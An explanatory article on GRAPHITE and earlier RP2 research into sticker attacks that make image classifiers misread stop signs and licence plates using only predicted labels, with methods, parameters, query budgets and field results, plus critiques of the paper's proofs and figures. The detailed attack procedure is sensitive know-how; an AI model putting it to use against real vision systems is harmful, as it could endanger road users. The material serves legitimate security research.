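# Atul Prakash and GRAPHITE: automatic sticker attacks on image classifiers using only their predicted labels

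## What the 2018 stop-sign attack did and what it still needed

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. A change too slight for a person to notice can switch the label. GRAPHITE makes adversarial examples out of stickers. It works out where to put them on a real object, such as a road sign, and what colours they should be, using only the labels that the classifier returns. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues described the method in *GRAPHITE* (2020), which the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy published in 2022.

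Atul Prakash, one of GRAPHITE's six authors, is a computer security professor at the University of Michigan, where he chairs the division of computer science and engineering. He also co-wrote the work GRAPHITE builds on, a 2018 attack on stop signs called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2.

### Why a real sign is harder to attack than a file

An attacker who alters a road sign, unlike one who alters a digital file, can't control the exact pixel values that reach the classifier. As a car moves towards the sign, its camera's distance and angle change from frame to frame. The light changes too, and the attacker can't control the trees or sky behind the sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced RP2, describes two more obstacles: a camera sensor may not register very faint changes, and printers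 reproduce colours with some error.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, measured how much distance weakens adversarial attacks. They digitally altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They calculated a "destruction rate", the share of successful digital attacks that fail after printing and photographing. For images altered in many small steps to fool YOLO, a widely used detection model, the rate was 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres.

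But one set of coarser patterns, made in a single step against a traffic-sign classifier, worked better from farther away. YOLO detected 47% of the signs with these patterns at 0.5 metres and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered prints. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the patterns' coarseness, which lets a camera still capture them from a distance.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, offered a general remedy, expectation over transformation (EoT). EoT optimises an attack's average success over many randomly changed copies of an image, rather than its success on the original alone. The copies may be rotated, rescaled, lightened, darkened or given added noise. In a test on 1,000 images, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of such copies on average. The team also 3D-printed a turtle that a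 standard classifier consistently labelled a rifle.

### How RP2 made its stickers

RP2 applies this kind of averaging to stickers on a full-size sign. It needs white-box access, which means the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients (the direction to change each pixel to move the output closer to what the attacker wants). The attacker picks a victim (the object to alter) and a target (the class the classifier should output instead). In the main experiment, the victim was a Stop sign and the target was Speed Limit 45.

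The attacker first collects photographs of the sign from various distances and angles and in various lights, then adds synthetic variety with random crops, brightness changes and spatial distortions. Eykholt and colleagues wanted real photographs in the mix because purely synthetic changes can miss physical effects. An optimiser then looks for the colour change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

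λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over views of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* )

Minimizing the last term trains the pattern to fool the classifier. In this term, xᵢ is one view of the sign, f is the classifier, y\* is the target, and J is a loss that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the target. Tᵢ keeps the pattern aligned with the sign, so if the sign is tilted in a photograph, the pattern is too.

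M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which pixels the attack may change and so sets the shape of the stickers. The first term measures the size of the change inside the mask, and λ sets how much that size counts.

The non-printability score (NPS) is a sum over the colours in the pattern. Each colour adds the product of its distances from every colour on a list of printable ones. A colour on the list adds nothing, because its distance from itself is zero, while a colour far from everything on the list adds a lot.

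This formula takes the mask as given, so a person had to choose it. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the mask's position affected how well an attack worked, so they ran the optimisation twice. In the first pass, the mask covered the whole sign, and the penalty on size was the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. That penalty favours leaving most pixels unchanged, so the remaining changes gather where the classifier is most vulnerable. The researchers looked at a picture of the result and placed a mask over those regions, shaping it to resemble graffiti or abstract art. The second pass recomputed the colours inside this mask with the L2 norm, which is based on squared changes and favours a few isolated pixels less strongly. They then printed the pattern, cut it out and stuck it on the sign.

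### What the stickers did

The main test used LISA-CNN, a small classifier that the team trained on the 17 most common signs in an American dataset. It classified 91% of its test images correctly. The team photographed the stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. With black and white stickers in an abstract-art pattern on the sign, LISA-CNN classified all 15 photos as Speed Limit 45. Some of the margins were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the model's confidence was 0.37 for Speed Limit 45 and 0.31 for Stop.

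For the moving test, they started about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour while recording on a phone, then classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. On a comparison drive with an unaltered sign, LISA-CNN labelled the sign correctly in every sampled frame.

The attack's success depended on the shape of the stickers. Stickers that imitated graffiti reading "LOVE" and "HATE" made the classifier predict the target class in only 10 of the 15 positions, and all five failures were at 10 feet or closer. A second classifier was trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes of sign, with American Stop signs in place of the German ones. New art stickers made it predict the target, Speed Limit 80, in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

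Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they used looser, partly random crops, the attack's average success at producing the attacker's chosen label fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on the GTSRB model. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, but often not the chosen one.

### The dispute over detectors

Cropping became the main point of dispute because a car's camera doesn't deliver neat pictures of single signs. The car needs an object detector, a model that locates, boxes and labels objects anywhere in a scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from an early version of the RP2 paper. Both detectors found every altered sign in the paper's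 table of photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues reported no detection percentages and thought the effects "so strong that there is no point in significance testing".

Lu and colleagues argued that a tight crop, resized to a standard 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the classifier gets the image. A detector's boxes are less precise, so the pattern's position within the box varies. Detectors also work at higher resolution and use the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

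That changed within two months. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, showed pictures and video of new stickers that hid a Stop sign from YOLO until the camera was close, though they gave no success rates. The same month, three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), published their own attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. It covered the whole face of a sign with a printed pattern and needed very large changes to work. Two milder patterns fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally once printed. With the brighter print of the most extreme pattern, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 1 of 35 frames against trees, but in 22 of 24 close-range frames against the sky. Patterns confined to a small patch, as a sticker would be, mostly failed.

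Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, changed RP2 in three ways. They used a new loss, the highest probability of "Stop sign" in any box in the scene, so that lowering it removed the sign from the detector's output. They moved and rotated the sign at random within the scene at every round of optimisation. They also penalised abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, which gave smoother patterns that worked from farther away. They then filmed the altered sign at distances of up to 30 feet and counted the frames in which the detector missed it.

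| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (same videos, internals not used) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These figures show that stickers on a real sign can fool a detector, but they are weaker evidence of danger on the road. Eykholt and colleagues give no miss rate for an unaltered sign under the same conditions, so the detector may have missed the sign in some frames even without stickers. The detector failed to see the sign rather than mistaking it for a speed limit sign, and nobody tested a complete driving system. The stickers failed in about four out of five frames outdoors against a detector whose internals the attack had not used. Lu's distinction matters for GRAPHITE too, because its road-sign attack, like the original RP2, targets a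 classifier.

### Scoring an attack over many views

RP2's loss depends on the classifier's internal numbers. For GRAPHITE, Feng and colleagues needed a score that an attacker could compute from labels alone. They used transform-robustness, the share of randomly simulated views in which the classifier gives the altered object the target label. Suppose the attacker submits 100 simulated views of a Stop sign with stickers on it, and the classifier labels 86 of them "Speed Limit 30," the target. The transform-robustness is then 86%, which was the score of one of the attacks the team later printed. This is an estimate because another 100 random views would give a slightly different count. Its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.

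Each simulated view in the traffic-sign experiments combines three kinds of change:

- **Viewpoint.** A homography, a 3 by 3 matrix that maps one view of a flat surface onto another, turns the sign by up to 50 degrees to either side and varies its distance. Small random shifts in the crop imitate a badly placed box.
- **Light.** Gamma correction scales each colour value to lie between 0 and 1 and raises it to a power γ, here between 1/3.5 and 3.5. With γ = 2, a mid-grey of 0.5 darkens to 0.25. Values of exactly 0 or 1 stay put whatever the power, which later caused trouble with blue stickers.
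- **Focus.** Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours. The simulation blurs only the sticker pattern, partly to allow for detail lost in printing.

Athalye's team had already used the same kind of measure, which they called "adversariality", to test finished attacks. GRAPHITE also uses it to guide the search for an attack.

### What the attacker gets to know

The attacker's access determines how useful such a score is. With white-box access, the attacker can use gradients to improve every pixel at once. With score-based access, the attacker can only submit images, but gets a probability for each class. If a new sticker lowers the probability of Stop from 0.9 to 0.7, the attacker knows that it helped. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the label "Stop" both times and learns nothing from the comparison. Averaging over 100 views restores some of that information, because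 a better sticker may succeed in 40 views where a worse one succeeded in 35.

Eykholt and colleagues defended the white-box setting by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's model, and that defenders should study the strongest opponent first. They left attacks without access to the model's internals as an open question. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model and attack it instead, but attacks aimed at a particular target class often don't carry over to the original model. Hard-label attacks need the least access, because they use only the predicted label, which any deployed classifier has to give its users.

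Feng and colleagues set three requirements for a practical attack. It should choose a small area for the stickers automatically, keep working when the viewpoint and light change, and need only the predicted label. RP2 met the second requirement. An earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner could choose a small set of pixels automatically, but it worked on digital images and needed gradients. Existing hard-label attacks, which use only the predicted label, were also digital and typically took tens or hundreds of thousands of queries, where a query is one image submitted for a prediction. As far as Feng and colleagues knew, GRAPHITE was the first method to meet all three requirements. The requirements conflict because smaller stickers leave less room for a pattern that survives a change of angle, and scoring a single sticker design over 100 views takes 100 queries.

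## How GRAPHITE chooses and colours stickers from predicted labels alone

RP2 optimised the colours of its stickers, but a person had to decide where they went. GRAPHITE treats position and colour as two unknowns in one problem. Feng and colleagues look for the mask M and the perturbation δ (the colour change inside the mask) that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ‖M‖₀ − average over views of [ F( t(x + M·δ) ) = y\* ]

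‖M‖₀ is the number of pixels in the mask, so the first term grows with the sticker's area, and λ sets how heavily that area counts. In the second term, x is the picture of the victim, t applies one random combination of viewpoint, light and focus, and F is the classifier, which returns a single label. The square bracket equals 1 if that label is the target y\* and 0 otherwise, so its average over the views is the transform-robustness. This average has a minus sign because the attacker wants it to be high.

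Neither term has a useful gradient, because the bracket stays at 0 or 1 until the label flips, and a pixel is either in the mask or out of it.

### How hard it is to find the best mask

GRAPHITE designs its road-sign stickers on a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, which allows 2^1,024 masks. That is too many to try, and Feng and colleagues argue in an appendix that a fast solution is unlikely because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check, and that a fast method of solving the problem would also solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check.

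Their formal version has a grid, a size limit r and a score for every connected mask. The question is whether some mask of at most r squares reaches a given score. The definition requires the score to be monotone, so adding squares to a mask can never lower its score.

The proof translates set cover, an NP-complete problem, into this form. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether k or fewer sets from a given list together contain every element of some collection. Feng and colleagues represent each set by a square along one edge of the grid. A mask scores 1 if its edge squares represent at most k sets and those sets cover the collection, and 0 otherwise. But that score isn't monotone. If a mask's edge squares represent exactly k sets that cover the collection, adding another edge square raises the count to k + 1 and drops the score from 1 to 0. The printed proof therefore doesn't establish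 the theorem as stated.

A small change to the score fixes this. A mask now scores 1 if it contains the whole row next to the edge and its edge squares correspond to sets that together cover the collection. Adding squares to a mask can't break either condition, so this score is monotone. If the row has n squares, a size limit of n + k allows at most k edge squares, and the row keeps them connected.

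Even with the repair, the theorem is about the hardest cases anyone could construct. It doesn't show that real classifiers produce such cases. Real transform-robustness also may not be monotone, since an extra piece of sticker can spoil a pattern. Still, the theorem gives a reason to settle for a good mask without a guarantee that it's the smallest.

### Carving the mask with gradients

An attacker with white-box access can find a good mask by starting with a large one and shrinking it. Feng and colleagues adapted the Carlini and Wagner attack, which alternates between attacking an image and dropping the pixel that contributes least. Their version starts with a mask over the whole sign and optimises the colours over many simulated views using projected gradient descent, which takes small steps along the gradient and keeps the changes within set limits.

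The program then multiplies each pixel's gradient by its colour change to estimate how much the pixel contributes to the attack. It removes the four small squares that contribute least, optimises the remaining colours again and repeats. It stops when it can no longer reach 80% transform-robustness and returns the last attack that reached it.

The team tested this on all 90 victim-target pairs from ten varied classes of sign. Transform-robustness averaged 77.5%, and the masks covered an average of 8.8% of the image. In 84 pairs, transform-robustness passed 80%, and the masks averaged 6.4% of the image. The overall averages imply that the other six pairs had about 35% transform-robustness and masks that covered about 43% of the image. When no attack reaches 80%, the program uses its first attack, which covers the whole sign.

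For comparison, the team optimised a fixed square, 6.9% of the image in area, in each of the four corners and in the centre. This averaged 10.2% transform-robustness and exceeded 80% in only 4 pairs. It ran the classifier 100,000 times per pair, while GRAPHITE ran it about 40,000 times. A corner of the picture may contain little of a round or eight-sided sign, so a search over more positions might have done better, though it would have needed more runs.

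### Three label-only versions that failed

Without gradients, the attacker cannot directly tell which pixels matter, because changing one pixel almost never changes the label. Feng and colleagues first tried the same cycle of attacking and cutting with gradients estimated from labels. They ran three versions on the same 90 pairs. Each version started from the difference between a picture of the target and a picture of the victim.

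Two of the versions used OPT-attack, an existing hard-label method for digital images. It takes a pattern of colour changes and uses binary search to find how strongly it must apply that pattern before the label flips to the target. This strength usually changes gradually as the pattern changes, so the attacker can estimate a gradient from it even though each query returns only a label. The third version used a procedure the team calls boosting, which tries to raise transform-robustness directly instead of measuring this strength.

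| Attack used between cuts | Successful pairs | Transform-robustness | Share of image in mask | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-attack on one view | 90 of 90 | 1.5% | 24% | 920,000 |
| OPT-attack over many views | 81 of 90 | 80.0% | 59% | 1,959,000 |
| Boosting | 81 of 90 | 97.9% | 97% | 5,500 |

*Averages over successful attacks only. For OPT-attack on one view, success means only that the unmoved image received the target label.*

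OPT-attack on one view fooled the classifier every time, but almost any change of angle or light made the attack fail. Feng, Fernandes and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Query-Efficient Physical Hard-Label Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, an early draft of the GRAPHITE paper. A digital attack looks for the faintest change that works, so it stays close to the boundary where the label flips. A physical attack can use strong colours inside a small area, and it must keep working when the view changes.

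The many-view version counted the label as flipped only when at least 80% of the views gave the target. This solved the robustness problem, but each step of the binary search needed a batch of queries. The method still searched for a boundary, and its successful attacks ended up almost exactly at the 80% threshold. It also never moved far from its starting pattern, so the finished images looked like the target sign.

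Boosting was robust and needed few queries, but it removed very little of the mask. At the start, the mask covers the whole image and the pattern is essentially a picture of the target. If the classifier already assigns the target label to all 100 views, and still does after a small random change, the measured difference is zero, and so are the gradient estimate and every pixel's estimated contribution. The program then can't rank the pixels, so it stops after one or two rounds of cutting.

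### Choosing where the stickers go

Feng and colleagues designed GRAPHITE to hold the colours fixed while it looks for a mask, then hold the mask fixed while it improves the colours. The initial colours come from an ordinary picture of the target. The team used sign pictures from the internet and its own photograph of a Stop sign, so the attack didn't depend on the classifier's training images. It assumed that the attacker knows the victim's outline in the picture.

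GRAPHITE designs its stickers for one particular victim image. In *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, Tao, An and colleagues later used predicted labels to make universal patches, which cause a chosen misclassification on any image that carries them.

The search for a mask is like covering a Stop sign with a print of a Speed Limit 30 sign, trimmed to the same shape, and then cutting holes in the print so that the Stop sign shows through. The aim is to cut away as much of the print as possible while the classifier still returns "Speed Limit 30" for most views.

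The program first tests a square of 4 by 4 pixels at every possible position on the sign. It cuts one square out of the print, measures transform-robustness over 100 views and puts the square back. The further the score falls, the more important the square. The program then sorts the squares from least to most important.

GRAPHITE uses squares of an intermediate size because removing a single pixel would rarely change any of the 100 labels, which would make the ranking useless, and large squares would allow only crude shapes. A square of 4 by 4 pixels is about 4 inches across on a 30-inch Stop sign, so the pieces are also practical to print and cut.

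Starting with a full print and removing pieces gives more information than starting with a bare Stop sign and adding them, because one small piece of a speed limit sign almost never produces the target label and nearly every piece would score zero. The team also tried adding pieces and measuring how far the share of "Stop" labels fell. This worked less well, perhaps because a piece that turns "Stop" into a third label looks as useful as one that turns it into the target.

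The program then makes a coarse cut. It looks for the largest group of squares it can discard from the unimportant end of the list while the remaining ones keep at least 85% transform-robustness. A binary search finds the cut-off in about ten measurements instead of hundreds, but relies on robustness falling fairly steadily as the program removes more squares. If the program can't reach 85%, it keeps all the squares.

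The last stage goes through the remaining squares one at a time, again starting with the least important. It removes a square if doing so lowers a score equal to λ times the mask's size plus the share of views that fail, unless transform-robustness would drop below 65%.

Feng and colleagues set λ to 5. Their formula defines a mask's size as a count of pixels, but in practice they probably used a fraction of the image. With a pixel count, removing even one pixel would outweigh any possible loss of robustness, so only the 65% floor would stop the cutting. Raising λ would then make no difference, yet the team suggests doing so when a mask comes out too large. If size is a fraction, removing a whole square is worthwhile when it lowers transform-robustness by less than about 8 percentage points.

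This stage is greedy, meaning that it accepts each improvement it finds and never undoes it. The ranking can also become outdated, because the program measured each square's importance with all the others in place. In a later draft, Feng and colleagues considered repeating the pass until no further cut helped, but judged that this would take too many queries. They kept the single careful pass because the coarse cut alone left much larger masks.

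### Choosing the colours

Boosting then starts with the mask fixed and the target's own colours inside it. It can work because averaging over views turns a yes-or-no label into a nearly smooth quantity. Suppose a grey sticker fools the classifier only if its brightness is above a threshold that depends on the view. In any one view, the label flips abruptly. But if the thresholds for 100 views are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, raising the brightness from 0.50 to 0.52 flips the label in about five views, and transform-robustness rises from 50% to 55%.

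In the same example, the method stops working below 0.3, where no view succeeds, and above 0.7, where every view does, because a small change in brightness there doesn't change how many views succeed. The mask search therefore needs its 65% floor. If it cut the sticker down until almost no view succeeded, boosting would have no differences in success rate to compare.

Boosting estimates a gradient by trying random changes. It draws a random direction u, which is a small recolouring of all the pixels in the mask at once, and computes:

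ĝ = [ TR(M, δ + βu) − TR(M, δ) ] / β × u

TR is the measured transform-robustness, and β sets the size of the trial change. With β = 1, the team's setting, u gets a weight of 0.03 if TR rises from 70% to 73%, and −0.02 if it falls from 70% to 68%. Averaging ten such trials gives a rough direction of improvement. The program changes the colours in that direction, measures TR again and repeats.

The team designed the pattern at 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit a picture of 244 by 244. This made the search easier by leaving fewer colours to choose, and it produced blockier patterns, which a camera can capture more easily.

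At 70% transform-robustness, estimates from two independent samples of 100 views would typically differ by about 6 percentage points through chance alone, twice the improvement in the example above. Testing both colourings on the same 100 views would remove much of this noise, because the classifier would give most views the same label both times.

To check that transform-robustness is smooth enough for this, Feng and colleagues estimated its local Lipschitz constant, the change in the score divided by the size of the change in colour. They ran boosting on three attacks on a Stop sign, with Speed Limit 30, Pedestrians and Turn Left Ahead as the targets, and used 1,000 views for each measurement. The highest value was 0.056, so with β = 1 no trial change moved the score by more than 5.6 percentage points.

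The check supports the claim that the score has no large jumps, at least near these three attacks. However, it covers only one victim and uses ten times as many views as the attack itself. A low Lipschitz constant also doesn't guarantee that boosting has a slope to follow. A flat score would have a constant of zero, and the earlier version of boosting failed because its score was flat.

The printed update rule has another error, a wrong sign. It subtracts the estimated gradient ĝ from the colours, as δ − ηĝ, where η is the step size. It should add ĝ, which points towards higher transform-robustness, the quantity boosting is supposed to maximise. The later draft has the same minus sign. Subtraction would be correct if ĝ were the gradient of the share of views that fail, which is what the mask score measures.

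### Where the queries go

Each boosting step tests ten random directions and then measures the new colours. Each of these 11 measurements takes 100 queries, so a step takes 1,100. The team limited boosting to 20,000 queries, enough for 18 steps and 180 random directions in all. That is a small sample, because an average mask has about 170 pixels with three colour values each, so boosting has roughly 500 numbers to adjust.

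Choosing the mask takes far more queries. A complete attack on a traffic sign averaged about 126,000, which leaves around 106,000 for the mask, or 1,060 measurements of 100 queries each. A square of 4 by 4 pixels fits into the 32 by 32 grid in 841 positions, so ranking them could take up to 84,100 queries, though a sign that doesn't fill the picture needs fewer. The binary search adds about 1,000, and the final pruning accounts for the rest. Feng and colleagues ran the classifier on their own hardware, where queries are quick. In the notes to their published code, they say an attack typically takes about ten minutes on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card.

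## How well it worked on traffic signs and licence plates

Each attack took about ten minutes, so Feng and colleagues could try GRAPHITE on every pairing of victim and target classes in GTSRB. With 43 victim classes and 42 possible targets for each, that made 1,806 pairs. The classifier had the same design as the second one in the RP2 study and labelled 97.7% of its test images correctly. On average, the attacks had 77.8% transform-robustness, covered 16.6% of the image and took 126,000 queries.

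### Which signs resisted

The program returned a sticker pattern for all 1,806 pairs, which Feng and colleagues report as finding attacks on all of them, but some of the patterns never worked. In separate results for the 90 pairs among ten of the signs, three pairs scored 0%: Yield to Stop, Pedestrians to Roundabout, and Caution to Roundabout.

All three victims are triangular signs. In the same 90 pairs, the 27 attacks on triangles averaged 61% transform-robustness, compared with 81% for the other 63. When the program trims the picture of a round or eight-sided target to a triangle, the target loses much of its outline, so the score often starts too low for the program to remove any of the mask. In 14 of the 27 attacks on triangles, the final mask still covered the whole sign.

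The team suggests shrinking the target picture until it fits inside the victim, but didn't test this. It did rerun all the pairs with stickers allowed anywhere in the picture. Average transform-robustness rose to 86.7% and the masks shrank to 14.4% of the image, using 149,000 queries. This helps an attacker who can alter a digital image, but someone attacking a real sign would have no surface for the stickers that fall outside it.

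Signs that already look alike were the easiest to confuse. Turning Speed Limit 80 into Speed Limit 30 took 13 of the 1,024 pixels in the design grid and worked in 97% of simulated views. Turning Caution into Pedestrians took 23 pixels and worked in 90% of views.

The mask sizes are shares of the whole picture, so each mask covers a larger share of the sign itself. A Yield sign takes up about 43% of its picture, so an average-sized mask of 170 pixels would cover 39% of the sign. The attack needed smaller masks on Stop signs, averaging 116 pixels, or 11% of the picture. An eight-sided sign can fill at most 83% of a square picture, so those stickers covered at least 14% of the sign.

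The classifier misclassified even unaltered signs in some of the simulated views. It recognised the plain Stop sign in 92% of views, Speed Limit 80 in 88% and End of Overtaking in 73%. Attacks on End of Overtaking succeeded in 82% of views on average, so the classifier assigned the target label to the altered sign more often than it recognised the plain one.

A score on 100 views might also be too high if the program tuned the attack on those same views. In *Robust Physical Hard-Label Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, an early draft of the GRAPHITE paper, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) rechecked one attack on 1,000 views, and its score fell from 93% to 90%.

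The team also tested the attack on 500 random pairs of images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. It averaged 87.4% transform-robustness, but with milder changes of view, because the classifier performed too poorly under the original ones even on unaltered photographs.

### Stickers on a real Stop sign

For the field test, the team printed stickers for three target labels and put each set on a 30-inch Stop sign. They took five photographs from each of 14 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, and repeated this under three kinds of lighting. They also filmed the sign while driving towards it in a private lot and classified every tenth frame. The percentages below are the share of images that the classifier gave the target label.

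| Target | Simulated views | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed Limit 30 | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% of 40 frames |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% of 39 frames |
| Turn Left Ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 19.0% of 42 frames |

The main text of the published paper covers the first two targets, for which the attack succeeded in 95% of 420 photographs. The third target, Turn Left Ahead, is in an appendix, and including its 210 photographs lowers the success rate to 76%. In a 2021 draft, Feng and colleagues listed all three targets in the main results table.

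The first two results are strong because the classifier labelled the plain Stop sign correctly in at least 95.7% of photographs under each kind of lighting, so its ordinary mistakes explain very little of the effect. The team reports no comparable figure for a drive past a plain sign.

Both attacks did better on the real sign than in simulation, probably because the photographs were taken from easier angles. The simulation used angles spread evenly up to 50 degrees to either side, an average of 25 degrees off centre. For the real sign, half of the 14 camera positions were straight in front, and the average angle was 12 degrees. The photographs also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because five pictures from one spot in the same light are nearly identical, and the team made only one sticker design for each target.

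In an earlier round of tests, Feng and colleagues used a different set of stickers on the Speed Limit 30 sign and took 140 photographs, half at midday and half in the evening. The classifier gave 92.9% of them the target label. All 40 photographs from 5 feet succeeded, though at 45 degrees the classifier's average confidence was only 0.45. The success rate was at least 80% at every position and differed by about three percentage points between midday and evening.

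RP2's success rates on a GTSRB classifier can't be compared directly with these, because the target there was Speed Limit 80 and the team had trained the model differently.

The classifier received photographs already cropped to the sign. The team cropped them using boxes from YOLOv3, a later version of the YOLO object detector. In some drive-by frames, mostly the distant ones at the start, YOLOv3 failed to produce a box, so a person cropped the image. GRAPHITE attacked only the classifier. YOLOv3, which has a stop sign class, still detected the sign with the stickers attached.

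### Why the blue stickers failed

A Turn Left Ahead sign is a white arrow on a blue disc. GRAPHITE takes its starting colours from a picture of the target, so it put a patch of blue over the "P" of "STOP". Many pixels in that patch were pure blue, which a computer stores as red 0, green 0 and blue 255, the maximum.

The simulation used gamma correction to imitate bright and dim light. Gamma correction leaves colour values of zero and the maximum unchanged, so pure blue looked the same in the brightest and darkest simulated views. It looked different outdoors because the printer had trouble with blue and sunlight washed the colour out further. In the drive-by video, the camera recorded the patch as roughly 96 red, 157 green and 211 blue, which is a pale sky blue. Gamma correction could not have produced that colour from the original at any setting, because the red and green values would have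 stayed at zero.

To test this explanation, Feng and colleagues digitally darkened the outdoor photographs and classified them again. The attack's success rate rose from 0% to 52.9%. For the drive-by frames, lowering the brightness and increasing the contrast raised it from 19.0% to 47.6%, and the attack then worked in all of the last 11 frames.

That is good evidence that the washed-out colour caused much of the attack's drop in success, but not all of it, since almost half the darkened photographs still failed. Indoors, where the camera reproduced the blue better, the attack still scored 24 points lower than in simulation.

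When the team added RP2's penalty on unprintable colours, GRAPHITE had fewer colours to choose from and so often couldn't find a good attack. They suggest modelling light and printing more accurately. Gamma correction also leaves pure black and pure white unchanged, so the problem with blue applies to them too.

An attacker could not have predicted from the simulation that the Turn Left Ahead attack would do worse outdoors than the Pedestrians attack. Turn Left Ahead scored 80% in simulation and Pedestrians scored 79%, but Pedestrians succeeded in every outdoor photograph.

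### Fewer queries or smaller stickers

Ranking the squares by importance takes much of GRAPHITE's queries but added little. Feng and colleagues ran all 1,806 pairs again with the squares in random order, which also meant dropping the coarse cut because it needs a ranked list. The average number of queries halved to 62,100, while transform-robustness fell from 77.8% to 76.4% and the masks grew from 16.6% to 17.2% of the image. The program still checks each square before removing it, and that check seems to account for most of the method's success.

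A second round of choosing the mask and then the colours was less worthwhile. On the 90 pairs, it shrank the average mask by 19%, from 172 pixels to 139, but used 65% more queries and lowered transform-robustness by about one point. In an earlier trial on one Stop sign, Feng and colleagues used 142,700 extra queries on repeated rounds and removed only four more pixels.

An attacker can also save queries by scoring each design on fewer simulated views. The team tried 10 to 100 views per score. With fewer views, the masks were generally larger and the finished attacks less robust, because noisier scores made it harder to choose what to remove from the mask next.

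### What 566 queries buys

With both savings pushed to the limit, using squares in random order and a single simulated view for each measurement, GRAPHITE found "successful" attacks on 92.2% of pairs with an average of 566 queries. The paper's abstract cites this result.

Feng and colleagues counted a pair as a success if its final transform-robustness was above 0%, so one view in a hundred was enough. The average transform-robustness over all 1,806 pairs was 19.9%, about a quarter of what the full method achieved. Some of the weakest successes may not have been caused by the stickers, because the classifier got the plain Speed Limit 80 sign wrong in 12% of simulated views. The team doesn't report how often such mistakes happen to match the target.

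The team justifies such a low bar by arguing that a sign that fools the classifier only occasionally could still cause an accident in the right conditions. That is a fair reason to study attacks that need few queries, but attacks like those in the field test took 131,000 queries on average, not 566.

Feng and colleagues contrast GRAPHITE's 566 queries with the tens or hundreds of thousands that they say all leading label-only attacks need. But a query count means little unless the attacks being compared face the same limit on how much they may change. With no limit, an attacker could paste the whole target image over the victim image and succeed with one query. OPT-attack, for instance, may alter every pixel and uses its queries to make the change fainter, while GRAPHITE limits where the change can go but not how strong it is.

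At least one earlier label-only attack needed fewer queries. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2020) agreed that researchers usually allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries, but they designed their attack to use at most 1,000. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses what to try next from a statistical model of the results so far, and it searches only a small family of simple patterns. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a fixed limit on the size of the change to each image.

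Attacks that alter only a few pixels are more similar to GRAPHITE. In *LSDAT* (2021), a label-only attack that changed about 4% of an ImageNet picture fooled a specially hardened classifier 73% of the time, with about 20 queries on average. When it changed 1% of the picture, it succeeded 44% of the time with 27 queries. Any wrong label counted as a success in these tests, whereas GRAPHITE has to produce one particular label.

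Forcing a classifier to give a chosen label is still hard when the attacker can change very little of the image. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, also begin with a picture that already fools the classifier and restore the original pixels group by group, much as GRAPHITE cuts holes in its print. Their program learns during the attack when to switch from large groups to small ones. When allowed to change 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, it obtained the chosen label in 61% of cases, compared with 25% and 0% for two older label-only methods. The masks in the 566-query attacks were much larger, averaging 10.5% of the image. But Zhou and colleagues attack only digital files, and their search doesn't test whether the pattern would survive a change of angle or light. GRAPHITE uses most of its queries for that test.

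### Licence plates

Feng and colleagues ran the road-sign tests on a classifier they had trained themselves. To test the attack on someone else's software, they chose OpenALPR, which finds and reads licence plates. OpenALPR gives a confidence score with each reading, but the team used only the result.

The sticker is a patterned frame that fits around the plate like a plate holder and leaves the characters uncovered. The attack counted as a success if the plate was misread in any way or not found. The frame fixes where the colours can go, but boosting started poorly with the frame alone. GRAPHITE therefore began with a grey rectangle over the plate and shrank it over three rounds, adjusting the colours each time, until the attack worked with only the frame.

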